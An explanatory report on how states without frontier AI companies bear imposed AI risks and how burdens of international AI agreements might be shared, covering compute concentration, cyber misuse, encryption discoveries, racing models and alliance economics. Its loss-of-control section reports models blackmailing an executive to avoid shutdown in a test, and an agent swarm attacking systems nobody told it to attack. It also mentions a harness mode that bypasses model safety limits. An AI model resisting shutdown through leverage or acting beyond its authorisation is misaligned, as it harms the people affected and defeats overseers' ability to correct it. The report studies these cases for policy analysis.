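# Countries that do not build frontier AI but bear its risks: sharing the burden of international AI agreements

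## Who builds frontier AI, who does not, and what there is to share

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and the work of building it. A general-purpose system can attempt almost any task that a person does with language or a computer, from writing software to reading contracts. ChatGPT and Claude run on such systems. A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier systems. Most countries have no such company, but cyberattacks, accidents and economic upheaval from these systems can still affect them.

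### What a frontier model needs

A developer trains a model by running text and other data through specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) a little at each step. The largest training runs use tens of trillions of word fragments and take more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The developer needs chips, data centres to house and power them, researchers who know how to run the process, and enough money to pay for it all before any income arrives.

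Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost every leading design. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries. China's figure is less certain because smugglers also bring chips in. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled in up to the end of 2025 would make up roughly a third of all China's computing power. The computing power in newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a latecomer that buys the same amount of computing power each quarter sees its share of the new supply halve in that time.

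The United States has 5,427 data centres by Stanford HAI's count, more than ten times as many as any other country. This figure does not reflect size, but the United States also has the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of its capacity. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are expected to make more than $720 billion in capital spending in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level. Few governments spend that much in a year. Digital Watch's *WEF paper warns of widening AI investment gap* reports a World Economic Forum estimate that the United States and China together attract around 65 per cent of AI investment, from chips to applications.

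Researchers are the most widely spread of these inputs. The United States still has more than any other country, but Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head, and the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. So far this has done little to spread model building to other countries. Stanford HAI, using a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Dror Poleg charted the same database in August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used for training.

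A country with none of these inputs can still use a model that somebody else has trained. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as each of the best downloadable models. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January at four months. The gap to the true frontier is probably greater because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they have not released.

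Open-weight models that trail the frontier by three months give other countries cheap access to near-frontier AI. But criminals get the same access, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

### Holders, non-holders and middle powers

A holder is a state that has a given technology, and other states are non-holders. Governments literally hold nuclear weapons, since they own the warheads. Frontier AI models belong to companies, and a state counts as a holder because its law reaches those companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes how each non-holder must govern models from abroad, made by companies "it cannot license or tax". A state that downloads a model is still in this position, because training largely fixes what the model can do, and this carries over to every product that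 uses it.

Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold they take from a 2025 California law. France and Canada come close to qualifying, because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put them below the threshold. Britain's status is less clear because Google DeepMind has its head office in London but its owner is in California. If the owner's location decides, Britain is a non-holder. The threshold is convenient because outsiders can estimate how much computation a company used even when it discloses nothing, but a company that trained more efficiently could reach the frontier while staying below the threshold.

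A middle power is a non-holder with enough wealth, industry or diplomatic weight to influence an agreement. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition, and writers on AI have tended to use the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that defining it by wealth leaves out states whose rules matter. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the study's sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Schwab and colleagues therefore count a state as a middle power on the basis of its market, regional influence or regulatory activity. The choice of definition bears on which states take part in negotiations. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, a European human-rights organisation, helped to negotiate its 2024 convention on AI,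 but none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

Non-holders also differ in what they bring to a negotiation. Some have companies in the chip supply chain that the holders cannot easily replace. Taiwan has TSMC's chip factories. According to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026), ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, which cost roughly $380 million each, and Japan is one of the few producers of the ultra-pure silicon that chips are made from. South Korea's SK Hynix provides most of the high-speed memory for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a commercial briefing.

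The European Union, India and Brazil have a different kind of influence, because companies want to sell to their populations and neighbouring governments may copy their laws. The EU has used this influence the most. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

Most states have little of either kind of leverage and are mainly exposed to what others build. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements in 14 layers and records which elements are supplied by firms from 47 countries and territories. American and Chinese firms appear in most or all layers. Firms from many countries in South America, Africa, Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Eastern Europe appear in only one or two, and around 150 states are not in the survey.

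The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. The Netherlands supplies the machines and also belongs to the EU, and South Korea builds more notable models than any country except the two holders. A place in the supply chain may also give a government less than it seems to. Vietnam hosts four of the 137 elements, but its own firms supply only one, so foreign companies run at least three of them.

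### Residual risk, restraint and cost

A burden is what a state bears because of a technology or an agreement about it. It takes three forms. Residual risk is the danger that remains after whatever precautions others have taken. Restraint is giving up a capability or activity that the state could have pursued, as the Netherlands does when it keeps ASML's most advanced machines from China. Cost is the money and staff a state puts into making an agreement work, and the trouble of letting inspectors in. Income that a state loses by giving up an activity counts as restraint rather than cost, so that the same loss is not counted twice.

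Under a hypothetical treaty, the United States and China test every new model before release and pay for the tests themselves. An island state with half a million people, no AI company and no prospect of one pays nothing and gives up nothing, because it has no AI development to restrict. Then a criminal group uses a model that passed the tests to break into the island's only power company, and the island loses power for a week. The island has borne residual risk, but neither restraint nor cost. If the treaty had also charged every state a fee, the island would have borne cost as well.

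A few companies in two countries decide how capable AI becomes and how carefully they build it, but the remaining danger can fall on anyone. Sharing the burden of an agreement to reduce that danger means dividing restraint and expense among states that contributed very unequally to it and differ greatly in their ability to protect themselves.

### Why agreements are under discussion now

Calls to pause AI go back at least to an open letter in 2023, and in 2026 people inside the AI companies began making them in large numbers. That July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and several founders of Anthropic, both leading American laboratories.

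On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, in which case it would hardly matter to the victims where the laboratory was.

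The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, the United States and other democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei ranked the possible deals with authoritarian governments by difficulty (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Sam Altman of OpenAI and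 Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said that development needed to slow down, and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too.

The plan classifies governments as democratic or authoritarian. This classification doesn't determine what a country with no frontier company would have to do under the plan or could ask for in return.

President Trump objected almost immediately, writing that the only guardrail the United States needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The fear behind these remarks is that if the United States slowed down, China would overtake it. Amodei answered that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. That is more convincing if China slows too, because on Raschka's figures a Chinese model is about three months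 behind the public American frontier, and a unilateral delay of a few months could use up much of the visible lead.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was also critical, calling the American discussion "fear-mongering". Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the essay was an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead". Amodei does have a commercial interest in the outcome, and he also wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China. These interests do not disprove the danger, but they give countries that buy their AI from these companies a reason to examine closely who would gain from a slowdown.

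Amodei compared a speed limit with the Cold War treaties that capped numbers of missiles, but the parties to those treaties were bargaining over their own arsenals. Four other treaties included states that had no such weapons, so they are closer to the problem of sharing burdens. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five nuclear-armed states agreed to negotiate disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology, while all other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban those weapons for every member. Of the two, only the latter has inspectors, who visit ordinary chemical factories even in countries that never had chemical weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and has a worldwide network of sensors to detect them, but it is still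 not in force because 44 named states must ratify it and several have not.

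## How the risks of AI reach countries that did not build it

An imposed risk is one that people in one country decide on and people in another suffer, as when fallout from nuclear tests reached islanders who had no nuclear weapons. A country accepts a risk when it chooses to buy or use AI itself. Suppose a hospital in Peru buys an American diagnostic model and the model misses a tumour. The risk was accepted, because someone in Peru could have turned down the purchase. If a criminal gang abroad uses the same model to lock the hospital's patient records, the risk was imposed, because no Peruvian took part in decisions about building, selling and safeguarding the model. A rough test for an imposed risk is whether it would remain if the country stopped using AI altogether. This one would, because the gang could still attack a hospital that had no AI.

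AI can harm countries that did not build it through cyberattacks and other misuse, loss of control, war, and lost jobs and tax revenue. Attackers using AI have already hurt people in many countries, and AI has begun to affect weapons and some young people's chances of getting a job. A runaway AI system, a war between countries that have frontier AI, and a large fall in other countries' tax revenue are still forecasts.

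### Cyberattack and other misuse

A hacker can break into a ministry's computers from another continent, and AI now does much of the work that once took a skilled team. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks with stated or credibly suspected AI use, has 80 entries for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI reportedly carried out attack work itself in 79 of the 2026 cases, up from 13 in 2025. The list counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from closer attention to such attacks.

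Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The most extensive campaign reached from Ukraine to North Africa. Its operator, who used the name JackPoterz, attacked more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) lists the tools: two families of Windows spyware, a kit for breaking into phones, a program that stole passwords from browsers, and a phishing platform that imitated government bodies. AI monitored whether security products had begun to recognise the malware, and when one did, AI agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware to get past it.

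*Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) describes how an operator copied mailboxes in bulk from makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. The operator also targeted travellers by breaking into companies that supply hotel Wi-Fi and redirecting guests' traffic. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, and registry data on over half a million companies. Anthropic matched the operator's behaviour to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

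An American company built the model, and a group apparently working for Russia misused it. The people whose identity records the group took lived in a third country, and that country's own use of AI did not expose them. The group also did not need the best model available. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its strongest classes of model, Fable and Mythos, and that case involved illicit copying, so safeguards on those models alone would not have protected the North African agency.

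It is harder to say how much of this harm is due to AI, since Midnight Blizzard was breaking into governments years before Claude existed. The imposed risk from AI is the extra damage the group could do with it. Anthropic thinks this extra damage is large, because a year earlier campaigns like this one would have needed many skilled operators. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish and, as Martin points out, gives no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

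Other governments have since reported attacks of their own. In November 2026 Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, which find and exploit weaknesses without step-by-step direction. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) mentions no major disruption, and nobody knows who was responsible. Italy's response team watched agents break into many systems within a few hours, and Britain's cybersecurity agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agents mostly exploit old weaknesses, such as missing passwords and outdated software, so a country can reduce this risk on its own. But it has less time to do so, because the number of AI attack tools publicly available online has nearly doubled since October,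 by the Swiss agency's count.

Biological misuse could do far more harm, because a pathogen released in one country would not stay there. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted attempts to develop biological weapons with Claude. An epidemic from such an attempt has been forecast but has not happened.

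### The encryption discoveries of late 2026

Banks, ministries and messaging services protect their data with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a password. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer could solve some of them quickly, so governments have been planning for years to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer.

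On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal version of Claude. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack two post-quantum encryption standards. The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The other three papers support the security of this type of encryption.

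The second discovery is more important for other countries, and its details are secret. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their migration at once (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both are moving up the migration of their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected systems.

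Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, and Whitehouse told organisations that such dates "aren't optional". *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that Australian agencies also called for faster migration. Britain and Australia are among America's closest intelligence partners. A government without such a partnership has to decide how much to spend on new encryption without knowing which of its systems have the weakness.

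A delay can do damage even if nobody can read the data yet, because spies can copy encrypted files now and decrypt them later. Murphy (2026), in *International Inequality and Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, explains the problem with an inequality named after the cryptographer Michele Mosca. Let X be the number of years that data must stay secret, Y the years that migration will take, and Z the years until someone can break the present encryption. Data is already at risk if

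X + Y > Z.

Suppose a health ministry must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs 10 years to move to new encryption. The records are safe if the old encryption holds for 35 years. If a laboratory abroad finds a method that cuts the 35 years to 15, a spy who copies the records today could read them while they still need to be secret, although nothing has changed inside the ministry. These figures are invented, and outsiders cannot tell whether the real discoveries shorten the time by decades or hardly at all.

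Murphy wrote in June 2026, before the discoveries, and was concerned with quantum computers, but the migration needed is the same. The US government expects to spend about $7.1 billion migrating federal systems by 2035, much of it to replace equipment that cannot run the new encryption. It describes this figure as "a rough order of magnitude", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Murphy expects the worldwide cost to be in the tens or hundreds of billions. A poor country that cannot pay must accept the vulnerability, disconnect critical systems from the internet or take the money from other state functions. Murphy recommends foreign help, starting with audits, because a government cannot estimate its costs until it has checked its systems.

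The AI companies created only part of this burden. The mathematical weaknesses always existed, and another laboratory or a hostile intelligence service might have found them and told nobody. Most of the migration was due anyway. The discoveries add the expense of hurrying, which will vary. People who use large cloud services and phones with automatic updates will get the new encryption without doing anything. But Segal (2026), in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, expects small firms with critical data on their own networks to struggle. A poor country's tax office or land registry may well be in the same position.

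### Loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. If such a system spread by hijacking computers, it could use a badly protected server in any country. Even a country that had banned AI would be exposed, and its only direct defence would be to secure its own machines.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers by giving them access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The American model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79 per cent. The scenario deliberately left the models few other options, so these percentages do not predict behaviour in ordinary use. They do suggest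 that a country could not avoid the problem by buying Chinese models instead of American ones.

The swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident acted outside any experiment. The internet takeover that Amodei fears is still a forecast. Whether it happens depends on how quickly the agents improve and how well companies contain them.

### War and military AI

AI can make weapons cheaper and more autonomous, and the countries they are used against may have no AI industry. In 2026 a Russian group used Claude's coding tool to write and test software for a swarm of explosive drones that would choose and attack targets without a pilot. Anthropic stopped the work, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). The company can cut off an account, but it cannot prevent the developers from continuing with a model they have downloaded. The fully autonomous swarm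 was still only a project, but this kind of harm has already begun, since drones with some AI guidance are flying in the war in Ukraine.

A larger fear is that AI advice could push nuclear powers into a war they would otherwise have avoided. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear states in a series of simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in nearly every game. The games are weak evidence about what governments would do, because nothing real was at stake and human leaders would still make the actual decision, but they do give officials reason not to assume that a model's advice will be cautious.

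### Jobs and tax revenue

When a British insurer replaces a call centre in Manila with an American AI service, the Philippines loses wages, the income tax on those wages and the sales tax on what the workers would have bought. The profit from the AI service goes to an American company that the Philippine government has little power to tax. Outsourcing employs roughly 1.8 million people in the Philippines. The government could forbid all use of AI at home and still lose such jobs, because the insurer chooses in London whether to replace the call centre.

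Cazzaniga and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-AI*, a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimate that AI could affect about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, with 60 per cent affected in advanced economies and 26 per cent in low-income ones. An affected job may disappear or become more productive, and the estimate does not separate jobs that foreign customers would cut from those that local employers would cut. The best evidence of actual job losses comes from a rich country, the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work. Those occupations included customer service, which is a bad sign for the Philippines, but a large loss of tax revenue there and in similar countries is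 still a forecast.

### Famine after somebody else's nuclear war

Researchers have tried to work out which countries would suffer most from a nuclear war, but no comparable study exists for an AI disaster. The victims of a nuclear war could include billions of people in countries that took no part, because soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years, and shorten or ruin growing seasons far from the fighting.

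*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) simulated six wars. It put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into a climate model, fed the resulting weather into models of fisheries and four major crops, and calculated how many people each country could feed. It assumed that international trade stops and that people eat half the crops that normally feed livestock. The table shows three of the six wars.

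| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 150 | 360 million | more than 5 billion |

India and Pakistan together have about 1.7 billion people. Even if all of them were among the 2.5 billion who would starve after a war between the two countries, some 800 million people would starve in countries that had not fought.

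Critics question both how much soot a nuclear war would send into the upper atmosphere and how many people would starve as a result. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, concluded that most of the soot from a war between India and Pakistan would stay low enough for rain to wash it out. In 2025 the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* found large uncertainties throughout the process, from how much of a city would burn to how high the smoke would rise. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade greatly mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) accepts that soot would block sunlight but shows that continued trade and a rapid change of crops could prevent much of the starvation. If so, deaths in countries that took no part in the war would depend heavily on whether food exporters kept selling.

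In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, including on countries far away. France, Russia and the United Kingdom, all nuclear-armed, voted against. The panel is due to report in 2027, more than eighty years after the first bombs. Countries without nuclear weapons have lived under this risk all that time without an agreed estimate of its size, and the science of AI risk is at a much earlier stage.

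### A model that a country's own citizens downloaded

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, and a student in Senegal downloads them and uses the model to empty the accounts of a Senegalese pension fund. This is partly an ordinary domestic crime, because Senegal can prosecute the student and could have protected the fund better.

Yet Senegal never decided to make the model available. Its government could hardly have stopped the download, and after publication even the Chinese company could not take the weights back. Safety training also offers limited protection. Italy's response team describes DeepSeek Harness, an open-source agent with a mode whose built-in prompt bypasses the underlying model's safety limits. The test from the start of this section helps only if "the country" means its government. The pension fund would remain exposed even if Senegal's ministries gave up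 AI entirely.

Asking who could have prevented the harm at each stage helps show which risks were imposed on Senegal. Before the model's weights were published, only the developer and the government with authority over it could have withheld them or tested them more thoroughly, so the existence of a dangerous tool is a risk imposed on Senegal. After publication, Senegal is responsible for its own policing and computer security, and for the harm that results from neglecting them. If Senegal had pressed for open weights in international talks, it would also have accepted some of the risk in exchange for cheap access.

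### A country that loses more from having no AI

Many governments, especially poorer ones, fear being excluded from AI more than they fear AI itself. Clinics with too few doctors are already losing patients, whereas a runaway AI may never appear. The UN trade and development agency's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of the seven main AI governance initiatives it examined. Those governments have good reason to suspect that the resulting safety rules will suit those who already have the technology. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti et al., 2025), another IMF study, estimates that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones, which would leave poor countries further behind.

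A country without AI might be missing a way to reduce medical errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16 per cent fewer errors of diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer errors of treatment than those without it. Patient outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the number of lives saved is unknown, but fewer errors matter a good deal where a second opinion is hard to get.

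Countries shut out of advanced AI are also more vulnerable to the risks that others impose on them. AI agents attack within hours and switch methods when a defender responds, so a ministry without its own AI is at a growing disadvantage. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that such advances have made middle powers anxious about their cybersecurity. A government that depends on a foreign model for its defence also risks the supplier withdrawing it.

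Losing out by lacking AI differs from having a risk imposed. No AI developer has harmed a clinic that lacks an AI assistant because it has no electricity. But if a treaty forbids the sale of the assistant, the country bears a loss from that restraint, which should be weighed against the treaty's benefits. A country could reasonably judge this loss larger than its expected harm from AI accidents, particularly if it thinks a global catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at several per cent will usually conclude the opposite, because a catastrophe would also kill the clinic's patients.

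The two sides disagree less about a treaty that leaves existing models on sale. The Nairobi clinics used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now far behind the frontier. A limit on building more capable systems would not have taken it away, although it would delay any better medicine they might bring. A limit on exporting models or publishing their weights could take away such help at once, so governments that fear exclusion have much more reason to resist it.

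## Why each country does too little for the safety of all

A government can take the dangers of AI seriously and still allow a project that is bad for the world, because most of the harm would fall on people in other countries. Economists use the term externality for a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A government can also free ride, which means leaving others to make AI safe and enjoying the result without contributing. Any country can free ride, but the externalities come mainly from countries that build frontier AI.

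### The host country's calculation

Suppose a company wants to train a model far more capable than any today. The country that hosts the project expects to gain G in profits, taxes and influence. With probability p the project causes a disaster that costs the whole world L, and the host bears a share h of that loss. A government that considers only its own country lets the project go ahead if

G > p·h·L.

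Suppose the host country gains 1 from a project (G), a disaster would cause a worldwide loss of 100 (L), and the host would bear 4 per cent of that loss (h = 0.04), roughly the American share of the world's population. The host would lose 4 in a disaster, so it breaks even at a risk of 25 per cent. If nobody else gains from the project, the world as a whole breaks even at a risk of 1 per cent. At any risk between 1 and 25 per cent, the host goes ahead even though the world would be better off if it did not. At 10 per cent, for instance, the host gains 1 and expects to lose 0.4, while everyone else expects to lose 9.6.

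The answer depends on how one measures h. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people but about a quarter of its income. If the disaster destroyed the same share of income everywhere, the United States would bear 25 of the 100 and would stop at a 4 per cent risk. China has about 17 per cent of the world's people, so on the population measure it would stop at a risk of about 6 per cent. Other things being equal, a country with more to lose is a safer host.

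Benefits can cross borders too. If the new model gave other countries medicines and cheap software worth 4, the world's break-even risk would rise to 5 per cent while the host's stayed at 25. If those benefits were worth 24, the two break-even risks would be equal, because the host would receive 4 per cent of the gains and bear 4 per cent of the losses. If they were worth more, the host would be more cautious than is best for the world. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases everywhere may think the benefits abroad are that large. A poor country has reason to doubt that it would get its share, because the IMF estimates that advanced economies would gain much more from AI.

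In the original example, the host and the world agree about very small and very large risks but disagree about moderate ones. The disagreement is most harmful just below the host's limit. At a risk of 24 per cent, the host expects a net gain of only 0.04 while everyone else expects to lose about 23, so a tiny payment would persuade the host to stop. At 2 per cent, others would have to pay 0.92 to avoid an expected loss of 1.92. Whether the potential victims ought to pay anything is a moral question.

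Whether a host stops depends on how large it believes the risk is. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. In the example, a 10 per cent risk is ten times the world's limit but too low to stop the host. Real governments may be more careless than the host, because the example assumes that the host counts its own losses properly. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies more spending on prevention than governments now undertake.

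### A rival that will build anyway

The calculation changes if a rival will build the same model regardless, with the same risk. The host then bears its share of a disaster whether it builds or not, so the loss drops out of the decision and any gain at all is reason enough to go ahead. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works this out for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all the mental work that humans do. Suppose that whoever deploys AGI first takes a prize worth V, that it is safe with probability π, that deploying it costs I, and that a disaster costs each side D. The expected payoffs are

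- going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- going second: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so going first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. With I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 100, each side prefers to go first once the prize is worth more than 1.25, but it can expect a net gain only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where both sides race even though each expects a net loss. Doubling D to 200 raises the upper limit to 51.25 and leaves the lower one at 1.25, so in this model a greater danger does not slow the race.

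A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's will hurry even more. Suppose it thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and the rival's with probability 0.7. Beating the rival is then worth another 10 to it, and it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan says Amodei, Altman and Musk have each justified their companies' work on such grounds. Tan proposes sharing the prize as one remedy. If the loser received 40 per cent of it, the lower limit would rise from 1.25 to 6.25, and at 50 per cent nobody would gain by going first.

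These results depend heavily on the assumption that the rival will build whatever happens. If either country expects the other to stop, it does better to stop too once the risk of disaster from building alone exceeds 1/(1 + k), where a disaster is k times as bad as winning is good. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that this threshold is 10 per cent if k is 9 and 1 per cent if k is 99.

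Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that a state may pause even if its rival races. They model two states seeking artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the ASI, while one that pauses works more slowly but safely. A safe win is worth 1, and if either state loses control, both suffer a loss of C. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. Under the paper's formulas, a mutual pause is then stable once C exceeds about 1.6, and each state pauses even if the other races once C exceeds about 8.9. Between these values, racing and pausing are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum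 (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner could dominate the loser completely. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 in the two-state model lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8.

The two models differ on whether one state's restraint makes anyone safer. In Tan's model it does not, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of finishing first, and doing so safely, so its pause lowers the danger for both. Tan's assumption fits the last weeks of a race better than its early years. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the choice before either side has committed itself, and finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs exceed the advantage of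 being first.

A country that builds frontier AI and believes the risk is very high will want restraint, as the rest of the world does, provided it expects its own restraint to reduce the risk. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma. Reliable verification would help because each side could see that the other had stopped.

### Why small allies pay less

Safety from an AI disaster is a public good, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines as something available to everyone that one party can use without leaving less for others. Nobody can withhold the benefit from a country that has contributed nothing, so each country is tempted to rely on the others' contributions.

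The classic account of how this works among states is *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966), which imagines two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same enemy. Each buys defence until one more unit would cost more than it is worth to that country. Suppose that on its own Big Atlantis would buy ten divisions and Little Atlantis four. Once they are allies, the ten divisions protect Little Atlantis better than its own four would have, so it has no need to buy any. In practice it will buy a few, because free protection leaves it with money to spare and it spends some of that on defence. The alliance still has too few divisions, because neither country counts what its forces are worth to its ally.

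NATO in 1964 roughly fitted this prediction. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Britain 7.0, Denmark 3.3 and Luxembourg 1.7. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Among 97 members of the United Nations, larger economies also paid more of their assessed dues, with a correlation of 0.40. For foreign aid, the correlation was strong in data for 1960 but not statistically significant for 1962.

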